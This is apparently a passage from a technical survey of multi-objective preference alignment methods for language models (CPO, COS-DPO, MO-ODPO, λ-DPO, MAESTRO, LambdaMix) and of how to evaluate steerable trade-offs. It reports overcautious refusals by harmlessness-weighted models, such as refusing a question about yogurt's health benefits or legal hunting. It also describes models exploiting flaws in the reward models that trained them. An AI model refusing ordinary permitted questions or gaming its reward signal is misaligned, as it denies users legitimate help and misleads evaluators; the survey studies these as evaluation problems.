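Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO), a 2024 method, extends DPO in this way. According to Lee and colleagues, the prompt states a desired level for each objective instead of a trade-off weight. For example, a user might ask for a helpfulness score of 5 and a harmlessness score of 3. For DPO to teach this, the preference labels must reflect how closely each response matches the requested scores, so a response that scores 3 for harmlessness can beat one that scores 5.

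Trade-off weights prevent two mistakes that users can make with target scores. In the earlier example, a user who asks for 9 on helpfulness and 8 on harmlessness wants something none of the four assistant versions can provide. A user who asks for 5 and 5 gets D, although B is better on both counts, with 7 and 6. Weights prevent both mistakes because every w selects the available version with the highest weighted total.

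However, a user can request a point on the front that no weighted sum would select, such as B if it scored 6 and 5.

The main drawback, as Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, is that CPO needs a score on every objective for every training response. Developers usually have a separate dataset for each objective, and scoring every response on all of them is laborious even when another model does the scoring.

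### COS-DPO: trade-off weights as the input

Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, start from the weighted sum of DPO losses, which otherwise requires a new model for each w. They give w to the policy and average over many values of it:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, L_i\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, w)\big)\Big]$$

Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. When the concentration α is 1, every w is equally likely. A smaller α favours extreme settings such as (0.95, 0.05), and a larger one favours balanced settings. Each training step draws one w and updates the model on the corresponding weighted loss, so a step takes about as much compute as in ordinary DPO.

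A language model's input is text, and Ren and colleagues did not want to write w as words. Their alternative, Hyper Prompt Tuning, works as follows:

1. Two small networks turn w into two narrow matrices.
2. The product of these matrices forms a mask, a grid of multipliers.
3. The mask rescales eight trainable vectors, which have the same format as the vectors that represent ordinary tokens.
4. The model reads the rescaled vectors before the prompt.

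These eight "virtual tokens" vary continuously with w, so a user can choose a value, such as 0.37, that did not appear in training.

#### What the fronts measure

The main test for language models used the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method had to produce 11 points on the front.

| Method | Models trained | GPT-2, hypervolume | GPT-2, hours | Alpaca-7B, hypervolume | Alpaca-7B, hours |
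|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO losses | 11 | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Merged DPO models | 2 | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 1 | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

On Alpaca-7B, one conditioned model matched 11 separately trained ones in about an eleventh of the time. The GPT-2 test also included MODPO, whose training was unstable when a trade-off weight was close to zero because its loss divides by that weight. Ren and colleagues suspect that MODPO also interacts badly with the trainable prefix, so the result is weak evidence about MODPO in general.

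The axes of these fronts are DPO losses on held-out preference pairs, so a good front means that the model ranks existing responses according to the requested balance. It doesn't establish that the model writes responses with that balance. A model's ranking and writing can reflect different balances, as they did in Erdogan's TS-DPO experiment.

COS-DPO also has the same target as the weighted loss, so even a perfectly trained model would reproduce weighted votes and the distortions they cause when one objective involves severe harm.

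#### Adding β as an input

A developer can imitate training at c times the original β by multiplying a COS-DPO model's difference from the reference model by λ = 1/c, as DeRa does.

Rescaling works only if β changes by the same factor for every objective. If the helpfulness loss uses β = 0.1 and the harmlessness loss uses 0.2, rescaling can turn these into 0.2 and 0.4, but not into 0.2 and 0.2. Ren and colleagues' second version, Temperature-COS-DPO, therefore samples a separate β for each objective during training and gives the model the relative sizes of the β values along with w. Rescaling then adjusts their overall size.

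They tested this version only on ranking web search results, with a small network that scores documents. Rescaling the first version moved the whole front, while the second could stretch it along one objective at a time. A language model may not respond as cleanly to several β values, especially because generation adds token-level error that ranking avoids.

### Multi-Objective Online DPO

Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), the method of Gupta and colleagues, writes w as text and generates its own preference pairs during training. It needs a reward model for each objective, so it gives up one of DPO's simplifications. In return, the labels can depend on w directly. For each training prompt x, the method takes these steps:

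1. **Sample the trade-off weights.** Draw w from a Dirichlet distribution and round each value to one decimal place.
2. **Add the prefix.** Put a short system instruction before the prompt, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Call the combined text x_w.
3. **Generate two responses.** Sample both from the current policy, given x_w.
4. **Score them.** Each reward model reads the original prompt and a response, without the prefix. Add the scores using w.
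5. **Form the pair.** The response with the higher total becomes y⁺ and the other becomes y⁻.
6. **Update the policy.** Apply the ordinary DPO loss with x_w as the prompt:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x_w)}\right)$$

Suppose the policy generates responses A and B from the running example. A has the higher total at w = (0.8, 0.2) and B at w = (0.5, 0.5), with the label flipping where the weight on helpfulness is 0.6. Ordinary DPO would train on contradictory labels for the same prompt and produce a compromise, but here the weights make the two prompts different, so the policy can learn both answers.

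Combining rewards before choosing the winner avoids the voting problem. But the label still doesn't record how much higher the winner's combined reward is, and a pair that always receives the same label keeps pushing the policy to widen the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. The resulting policy may not maximize the weighted reward minus the KL penalty.

The scale of the rewards also affects the labels. If harmlessness scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, harmlessness will determine most labels even at w = (0.8, 0.2). Gupta and colleagues rescale every reward to roughly the range from 0 to 1 before adding them.

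#### Results with PaLM 2

They trained two small versions of PaLM 2, called XS and XXS, on two tasks. One used HH-RLHF, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with one reward for overall quality, which favoured comprehensive summaries, and another for whether the post supports the summary, which favoured concise ones.

There were four baselines:

- rewarded soups, which merge single-objective models trained by reinforcement learning;
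- the same merging with models trained by online DPO;
- a prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning, with the same prefix as MO-ODPO;
- Rewards-in-Context, which puts target rewards in the prompt and trains by imitating selected responses.

All the methods had similar training budgets. For instance, the two conditioned models trained online got two passes through the data, while each of the two models to be merged got one.

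At 11 values of w, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of three baselines on both tasks and at both model sizes. It did not dominate the front of the merged online-DPO models, which covered a very wide range and reached the highest score on each single objective. Someone who wants only helpfulness or only harmlessness would do better with one of those models. MO-ODPO gave better combinations in between, because each model used in the merge was trained on one objective and does poorly on the other, which weakens the merged models in the middle of the front. The claim in the paper's abstract that MO-ODPO dominates existing baselines is therefore too strong.

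Gupta and colleagues measured these fronts with the same reward models they used in training, so they also had a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses at w = (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the baselines. The smallest lead was over the prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning. That suggests much of the benefit comes from conditioning rather than from DPO, though reinforcement learning also gave a narrower range of trade-offs.

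In one published example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With helpfulness set to 0.8, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement learning baseline suggested inventing skills and qualifications. With harmlessness set to 0.8, both refused. MO-ODPO was evidently still cautious at a high helpfulness setting. Most developers would welcome this, but a user could not have predicted it from the setting alone.

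#### When the front collapses

Conditioned models can fail by ignoring w over part or all of its range. On HH-RLHF, a low concentration α produced a model with two modes, one helpful and one harmless, and little in between. On summaries, a high α made the responses cluster around one balance. The best α was 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for summaries. Because the best value depends on the objectives, a developer has to find it by testing.

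After one pass through the summarization data, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than Rewards-in-Context but covered only a small range of trade-offs. Further training passes widened that range considerably.

Lee and colleagues had less success when they tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B, training LoRA adapters instead of the full network. They tried three learning rates, three values of α and two of β, but the fronts stayed collapsed. Longer training improved the rewards slightly without spreading the points.

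Their explanation follows from step 5. The model learns about w from a pair only if some values of w reverse the label. If one response is both more helpful and more harmless than the other, it is preferred at every value of w, and the model learns to produce better responses while ignoring the prefix. The starting model must therefore already generate responses that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently. The original experiments used full fine-tuning, a different model and longer training, any of which could account for the difference. Still, a developer planning to use MO-ODPO with a small adapter should check the spread early.

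### λ-DPO: trade-off weights that the policy never receives

In *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Small-Scale Model Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) also claim that users can adjust the balance at inference time. The λ in the name of their method, λ-DPO, refers to the trade-off weights (written w here), not to DeRa's strength setting.

λ-DPO trains on lists of responses instead of pairs. For each prompt, objective k supplies a target distribution p_k over the N listed responses, giving more probability to the better ones. The trade-off weights mix these distributions:

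$$p_w(y_i \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid x)$$

The policy has its own distribution over the list, which depends on its log ratios to the reference model:

$$P_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\big[\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big]^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big]^{\beta}}$$

Training draws different values of w and moves P_θ closer to the target p_w for each one. This resembles COS-DPO, but P_θ does not take w as an input, so only the target changes with w.

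Since the target is linear in w, averaging the loss over w gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\theta) &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\Big[\sum_i \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid x)\, \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] \\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]\, p_k(y_i \mid x)\, \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] \\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i p_{\bar w}(y_i \mid x)\, \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big], \qquad \bar w = \mathbb{E}[w]
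\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the fact that log P_θ is the same for every w. The last line is the loss for one fixed setting, the average w̄. Sampling w uniformly over four objectives therefore has the same optimum as setting all four weights to one quarter, and only makes the individual updates noisier. In COS-DPO, log P_θ also depends on w, so it cannot move outside the average, and the model can learn a different answer for each setting.

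A loss like this might still allow conditioning if w entered the model somewhere the formulas don't show, but Sun and colleagues rule out the usual places. They describe control "without modifying prompts, decoding strategies, or model architecture", and elsewhere without changing the model's parameters, which leaves nothing for a new w to act on. They compare λ-DPO to universal value functions, a reinforcement learning technique that handles many goals in one network, but those functions take the goal as an input.

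The experiments do not fill the gap, because none of them changes w on a trained model. One ablation tests settings such as (1, 0, 0, 0), which puts all the emphasis on helpfulness, and (0, 1, 0, 0), which puts it all on honesty, but with a separately trained model for each setting. The four single-objective models averaged between 45.4% and 46.0% on six general benchmarks, and the model with equal trade-off weights averaged 46.1%.

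Sun and colleagues also propose a scheduler that more often samples values of w that it predicts will give high benchmark accuracy. This changes the average w but does not give the model w as an input. In their published example, which lists ten sampled settings and their probabilities, the average is about (0.20, 0.23, 0.32, 0.25). If the scheduler kept those probabilities, a developer could train at that one setting and have the same optimum.

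λ-DPO produces a policy with one fixed balance, unless the training code supplies w to the model in a way the paper does not mention. It may still be a useful training method. It beat ordinary DPO on all six benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and on five of six with Qwen 1.8B Chat, plausibly because it learns from whole lists. These gains do not show that the balance can be adjusted at inference time.

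### Conditioning with reinforcement learning

Two methods from late 2026 also condition the model on w, but train it by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Training therefore uses the size of each reward, which MO-ODPO discards when it picks the preferred response. One method changes which values of w the model is trained on, and the other changes how w enters the network.

#### MAESTRO: practising the worst settings

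Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO because the best Dirichlet concentration differs between tasks, as it did for MO-ODPO. In their tests on HH-RLHF, sampling mostly balanced settings worked best of three fixed choices for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but worst for trading humour against helpfulness.

MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. The policy tries to maximise the weighted reward, while an adversary chooses the distribution of w that makes the average reward as low as possible:

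$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

The concentration α now has a separate value for each objective, so the distribution can lean towards one side as well as spread out or narrow. Each round has three parts:

1. Sample eight settings of w, generate a response for each and score it.
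2. Estimate how raising each α_i would change the average score, then move α_i in the direction that lowers it.
3. Draw new settings from the updated distribution and train the policy on them with PPO.

Lee and colleagues compute the adversary's scores from a smoothed ranking within the batch instead of raw rewards, because otherwise an objective with numerically large rewards would dominate the choice of w. The policy still trains on the raw rewards.

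But a low reward does not always mean that the policy needs more training. With responses A, B and C, the best possible total is 2 at either extreme but only 1.2 at w = (0.6, 0.4). The adversary would favour that setting even if the policy were already optimal there. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible reward would avoid this, but would require knowing that reward for every w.

The adversary matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, and the gain was much larger for humour against helpfulness. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails. "Worst setting" is the lowest weighted reward at any tested w, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness against helpfulness.

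| Method | Models trained | Harmless–helpful, hypervolume | Harmless–helpful, worst setting | Humour–helpful, hypervolume | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 1 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 9.0 |

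Bone Soups merges models trained on mixtures of the rewards instead of single rewards. Panacea builds w into the adapter and trains under a fixed distribution. MAESTRO also matched or exceeded separate models trained by reinforcement learning for each of 11 settings, which together took 102 GPU hours to train. On summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume was level with that of Bone Soups, and it ranked third in average weighted reward. The two rewards in that task were nearly independent, which left little to trade off.

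When Lee and colleagues scored the same harmless–helpful responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead. Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply, probably because it had learned the quirks of the reward models used to train it.

Changing the trade-off weights changes how the model answers a question about which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, although hunting is legal in many places.

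None of the methods in the table uses DPO. MO-ODPO appears only in the failed reproduction, and the main experiments include neither CPO nor COS-DPO. MAESTRO's results therefore support training with an adversary, but they do not show that MAESTRO would beat a DPO-based conditioned model that worked as intended.

#### LambdaMix: adapters that learn together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, use w to adjust the model's parameters instead of putting it in the prompt. Their method, LambdaMix, has one LoRA adapter per objective and adds the adapters' changes to a frozen base model in proportion to w. LambdaMix uses this weighted sum throughout training, so the adapters learn from responses they produced together, whereas merging separately trained adapters applies the same sum only after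 training.

For each update, the method selects a w, mixes the adapters and generates eight responses to each prompt. It scores every response on every objective, then standardises each objective's eight scores for a prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It combines the standardised scores using the same w and uses the result to update both adapters. Training begins at w = (0.5, 0.5) and gradually includes more extreme settings.

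Standardising the rewards changes what w means. If eight responses are almost equally harmless, small differences in harmlessness count as much as large differences in helpfulness. The method therefore does not maximise a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. Standardising improved hypervolume for helpfulness against harmlessness on all four models tested. However, it reduced hypervolume on two of the four in a mathematics task and on both models in a rewriting task.

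The most informative experiment varied w in only one of the two places where it appears. In the table, the span is the difference between a model's highest and lowest average score as w changes. The prompt-conditioned model took w as numbers in the prompt and was trained by reinforcement learning on the same number of responses.

| Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
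|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Only the adapter mixture varies in training | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Only the reward combination varies in training | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither varies in training | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | 0.776 | 0.300 | 0.379 |

Varying only the reward combination gave users almost no control. This setup resembles λ-DPO, because the trade-off weights affect the training signal while the same policy produces the responses. Varying only the mixture also failed, because every mixture was trained towards the same balance. The model therefore has to receive w, and the feedback has to change with w.

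The prompt-conditioned model covered a much narrower range than LambdaMix. Over ten steps in w, its helpfulness score moved in the wrong direction three times and its harmlessness score twice, compared with once and never for LambdaMix. But both methods trained on only about 4,000 prompts. Given how much MO-ODPO's range widened with further training, a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

LambdaMix also gave orderly control over objectives that a program can check. Qwen3.6-27B had to solve school mathematics problems while following rules about format, length or word use. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% and compliance fell from 97.8% to 74.5%, with no reversals. The results were weaker on Olmo 3 7B, where a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a larger hypervolume on both this task and the safety task.

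Karouzos and Aletras include one DPO-based method, Preference Vector, in their helpfulness and harmlessness test. LambdaMix had a larger hypervolume on all four models. On the two larger Qwen models, for every Preference Vector setting, at least one LambdaMix setting scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favours LambdaMix, because LambdaMix apparently trained on the same reward models that scored the answers, while Preference Vector learned from preference pairs. Preference Vector also merges separately trained models instead of conditioning one model on the trade-off. The experiments leave out MO-ODPO, COS-DPO and CPO, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning and how much from training the adapters together.

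## Testing whether the control works and choosing a method

Papers on adjustable models differ in their objectives, baselines and judges, so published scores rarely settle whether a control will work on a particular model. A developer can first run the model on the same prompts at two settings and compare the next-token probabilities, which requires no scoring. If the probabilities match on every prompt, the setting has no effect. For best-of-N, the developer would compare the selected responses instead. λ-DPO, as its paper describes it, would fail this test because the policy has no input for w. DeRa would pass even though its setting changes only the strength of alignment, so passing shows only that the setting has some effect.

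Testing what the control does involves generating responses to the same few hundred prompts at eleven settings, from w = (0, 1) to (1, 0), scoring every response on every objective, and plotting the average scores at each setting. Each point needs a label showing its setting, because a control that runs backwards can trace the same front as one that works.

### What hypervolume measures

Most papers summarise the plot by its hypervolume. With two objectives, each point forms the corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a reference point chosen to be worse than every result. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

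Suppose the settings (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) produce average scores of (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.2). Measured from the origin, the hypervolume is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

A model whose results cluster at (0.55, 0.65), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.65, 0.55) covers only 0.415, so the first model, with its wider range, scores higher here. But hypervolume depends only on the set of points, so the first model would still score 0.48 if it gave its most helpful answers when the user asked for the most harmless ones, and vice versa.

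| Results at the three settings | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Direction | Range of each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6), (0.9, 0.2) | 0.480 | 0.75 | Correct | 0.7 |
| The same points in reverse order | 0.480 | 0.38 | Backwards | 0.7 |
| (0.55, 0.65), (0.6, 0.6), (0.65, 0.55) | 0.415 | 0.63 | Correct | 0.1 |
| (0.7, 0.7) at every setting | 0.490 | 0.70 | None | 0 |

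The model in the last row has the largest hypervolume even though it has no control. The average weighted reward, which multiplies each result by the w the user requested, detects the reversed control. But it still mixes quality with control, so a fixed model at (0.8, 0.8) would score 0.80 and beat the working control in the first row. Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best and worst weighted rewards across settings, which is supposed to be better when smaller. They warn that a model can have a small gap because it ignores w, and the fixed model's gap is zero.

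Real systems show the same problem. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026), one game-playing agent took w as an input and another, trained with ordinary PPO, did not, so nobody could adjust it. The PPO agent still had the larger hypervolume in two of three games, 1.33 against 0.37 in a battle arena game and 1.17 against 1.02 in Snake.

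Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Moving that point from the origin to (0.2, 0.2), the worst score on each objective, reduces the first model's hypervolume to 0.16 and the cluster's to 0.195, which reverses their ranking. Lee and colleagues place theirs below the worst score by a tenth of the range. Here that would be (0.13, 0.13), where the two models tie at 0.263. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same reward models, scaling and reference point.

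### Direction, size and side effects

A rank correlation between the settings and the scores tests whether raising a setting tends to raise the score. De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend computing it separately for each objective. For their adjustable Snake agent, Spearman's correlation was 0.96 for the death reward, −0.16 for the food reward and −0.66 for the "corpse" reward. The average of 0.05 would have hidden that the death control worked almost perfectly while the corpse control worked backwards.

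Kendall's τ is an alternative that is easy to compute by hand. It is the number of pairs of settings in the right order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the TS-DPO experiment, raising the brevity coefficient through 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 gave verbosity scores of 55.1, 58.8, 59.7, 51.7 and 20.6. The higher coefficient gave lower verbosity in seven of the ten pairs and higher verbosity in three, so τ is 0.4. Someone who tested only 0 and 5 would have seen a large drop in verbosity and missed the rise between 0 and 1.

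Testing more settings makes a good result less likely to happen by chance. The chance that a random ordering is perfect is 1 in 6 for three settings, 1 in 120 for five, and about 1 in 40 million for eleven.

Ordering and hypervolume can also rank methods differently. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods, including its own, MOC, a model conditioned on w and trained by reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context came second on hypervolume but last on τ, averaging 0.85, while rewarded soups came last on hypervolume but had a τ of 0.98. MOC had the largest hypervolume and a perfect τ of 1. The paper describes MOC as significantly better than every baseline on τ, but separately trained RLHF models also scored 1, measured on five settings instead of eleven.

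He et al. calculated τ from the angle of each pair of rewards, which describes the balance between them. Suppose a user asks for more helpfulness, and the helpfulness score falls from 0.6 to 0.55 while the other score falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The balance has shifted towards helpfulness even though helpfulness fell. Calculating a separate correlation for each objective would reveal this drop.

A control can show a perfect correlation and still be too weak to notice, as with the cluster in the table, so a test should also report the range of each score. A narrow range can come from the choice of objectives as well as from the method. To check for this before training anything, a developer can measure, as Lee and colleagues did, how often two reward models agree on which of two responses from the starting model is better. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed 26% of the time.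 Those for faithfulness and one measure of summary quality agreed 44% of the time, close to chance. With the second pair of objectives, MAESTRO's results collapsed to a single point, and even separate models trained for each setting spread out only slightly.

#### Changes nobody asked for

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure two kinds of error when a model rewrites a text. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality is the size of the unrequested change, as a fraction of the whole change. Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.3 and length to stay the same, but both rise by 0.2. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, and orthogonality is 0.2/0.283, or 0.71.

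They tested 2,048 such requests on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas measured all four, so errors in a reward model could not distort the results. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, about as bad as the example. More detailed prompts did not help. Choosing the best of many responses helped but took a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning reduced the errors without removing the side effects. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

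*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, uses a related measure called selectivity. The study changes one preference at a time and compares the effect on the intended objective with the effect on the others. A selectivity above 1 means the intended effect is larger on average. Raising one trade-off weight lowers the rest, so some effect on the other objectives is unavoidable. The measure is more useful for qualities the user expects to stay the same.

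### New settings and general ability

A conditioned model might memorise the settings it saw in training, so the sweep should include settings it did not see. He et al. trained MOC on eleven settings in steps of 0.1, then tested it on four random sets of new values. The rewards still followed the requested order without any obvious loss of quality. Training had included both extremes, so the test covered only values in between. Handling a new objective is harder, and MAESTRO partly succeeded at this when Lee et al. changed only the descriptions in the prompt.

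General ability also needs checking at every available setting, because the developer may have tuned the default most carefully. InRa's mathematics scores, for example, fall at high λ. A small set of tests for mathematics, factual knowledge, instruction following and repetitive text would catch most such failures.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects into one score. It recalculates the score with a million random weightings to test whether the conclusions depend on how much each measure counts. When the measures counted roughly equally, other methods almost never beat simple prompting on both the strength of the intended effect and the side effects. The tests used two Gemma 2 models, and the result may not carry over to trade-offs between objectives, but it is still a good reason to include a plain instruction as a baseline in any test.

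### When the judge also trained the model

A model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward models used to train it. If the same reward models score its final answers, exploiting those mistakes looks like progress. Gupta and colleagues said they added a separate judge for this reason.

On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues found that models set to favour harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a different one penalised them. The problem affected every method they compared, so a ranking based on the original reward model would not have revealed it.

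The final evaluation should therefore use at least one judge for each objective that was not used in training. A second reward model is only a partial safeguard, since it may have learned from similar data. For qualities such as length, a direct count is better than any reward model. People should also read sample answers from both ends of the sweep, where refusals, copied text and broken grammar are most likely.

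### The methods compared

The table counts only the training needed beyond the starting model. "Pairs" means preference pairs labelled separately for each objective.

| Approach | Models to train | Data needed | Memory and time during generation | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | None | None | One model | A direction, with an unreliable amount |
| DeRa | None | None, but requires the reference model | Two models and about twice the time | Strength only |
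| Best-of-N | A scorer per objective, unless suitable ones exist | Pairs for any new scorers | The model and its scorers, with N responses per prompt | Any w, limited to the responses generated |
| Weighted losses, RACO | One per setting | Pairs | One model per request, with every setting in storage | Trained settings only |
| MODPO | One per setting, plus reward models | Pairs | One model per request, with every setting in storage | Trained settings only |
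| MOD | One per objective | Pairs | Every model runs for every token | Any w |
| GenARM | One reward model per objective | Pairs | The base model and every reward model run for every token | Any w, and strength |
| PARM, UniARM | One reward model | Pairs, plus reward models for UniARM's added loss | The base model and one reward model run for every token | Any w, and strength |
| Merging | One per objective, or two for Preference Vector | Pairs | Normal speed, with a merged copy or set of adapters per setting | Coefficients that need testing |
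| CPO | One | Scores on every objective for every response | One model | Target scores |
| COS-DPO | One | Pairs | One model | Any w |
| MO-ODPO | One | Prompts and a reward model per objective | One model | w in steps of 0.1 |
| MAESTRO, MOC | One | Prompts and a reward model per objective | One model | Any w |
| LambdaMix | One adapter per objective, trained together | Prompts and a reward model per objective | One model with small adapters | Any w |

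Papers count these requirements differently. Gupta and colleagues' own comparison lists no special requirement for MO-ODPO, although it needs a reward model for each objective. Lee and colleagues list the range of each reward as a requirement, which MO-ODPO uses for rescaling. Gupta and colleagues mark merging as needing more computation at inference time because they count merging again for every new setting.

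### Which method to choose

Before choosing a method, a developer should check that the objectives conflict and that a plain instruction is not enough. If "answer in under 100 words" works reliably, training a model to trade brevity against detail is probably a waste of effort. The choice of method then depends on the models and data available.

#### Only a finished DPO model

1. Test instructions in the prompt with a full sweep, including phrases such as "slightly shorter" and "much shorter".
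2. If the complaint is that DPO changed the model too much or too little overall, and the reference model is available, use DeRa. Once a good λ is known, retraining at the corresponding β avoids the cost of running two models.
3. If the complaint concerns the balance between objectives, look for existing reward models that score them and use best-of-N. Start with a small N and check whether the candidates differ enough to give the user a real choice.
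4. If no suitable scorers exist, collect preference pairs for each objective. Nothing in the finished model can replace them.

#### Separate preference datasets

If users need only two or three fixed settings, training a separate model for each is simplest. When reliable reward models are available, MODPO is a better choice than weighted losses because it optimizes for the weighted reward instead of a weighted vote.

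A developer who wants a continuous control can train one DPO adapter per objective from the same checkpoint, then compare merging the adapters with MOD. Merging is better if its Pareto front is close to MOD's, because it runs faster. If merging's front is much worse and MOD is too slow, the developer can use COS-DPO to train a single model on the same data, but has to test the model's generated answers as well as its rankings.

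When the main model is too large to train, a small reward model can guide it instead. PARM is a sensible starting point when there are several objectives because it needs only one reward model.

COS-DPO and weighted losses are poor choices for severe harms because they count how often a response is preferred without measuring how severe the harm is. With any method, the developer needs severity scores or a separate safety check.

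#### Freedom to retrain

With good reward models and enough compute, a conditioned model is the best option for a service with many users, because one model serves every setting at normal speed. LambdaMix and MAESTRO have the strongest recent results, though neither paper compares its method with a working MO-ODPO model. MO-ODPO is simpler for a team that already runs online DPO, but it may need full fine-tuning.

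A short trial, with one training pass on a small set of prompts, can prevent an expensive failure by showing the range of each objective. If the range is narrow, the next step is to check whether the starting model's responses offer different trade-offs, and then to try longer training or a different distribution of w. An ordinary DPO model with a fixed balance serves as a baseline. If it beats the conditioned model at every setting, the control reduces quality too much.

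### Who should choose the setting

#### Automatic choice

A setting of w = (0.7, 0.3) means little to most people. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that users often don't know how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, for instance when asking for advice on a sensitive political topic. The researchers train a small network to predict suitable trade-off weights from the prompt alone.

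The training targets come from ordinary preference data. Several reward models score the preferred response to each prompt, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{r_k(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest score. The idea is that people preferred the response because it struck the right balance, so its scores should reflect that balance.

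That reasoning has a gap, because a high score doesn't mean the objective mattered. The formula could give harmlessness a large weight for a question about pasta just because almost any answer would be harmless. The targets also depend on an arbitrary zero point. With τ = 1, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score doesn't change any comparison between responses, but it makes the weights equal. The targets are therefore meaningful only if the reward models share a common scale.

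Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning with equal weights for every prompt won 44.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Using the predicted weights raised this to 63.5%, and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.4% to 47.3%. These models received only the prompt, so a user could not change the balance afterwards.

A second version puts the weights in the prompt, with defaults from the network that the user can replace. At equal weights, this version beat Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness (0.57 against 0.34) and helpfulness (2.10 against 2.00). This result supports using the predicted weights in training, but it does not test whether users would agree with the defaults.

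Liu and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that prompt-specific weights are better than fixed ones. It gives a lower bound on each method's shortfall from the best policy, and the bound for prompt-specific weights shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. This doesn't show that the shortfall itself shrinks to zero, which would require an upper bound. The theorem also assumes that each prompt has one correct set of weights, but two users may want different answers to the same prompt.

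#### User control

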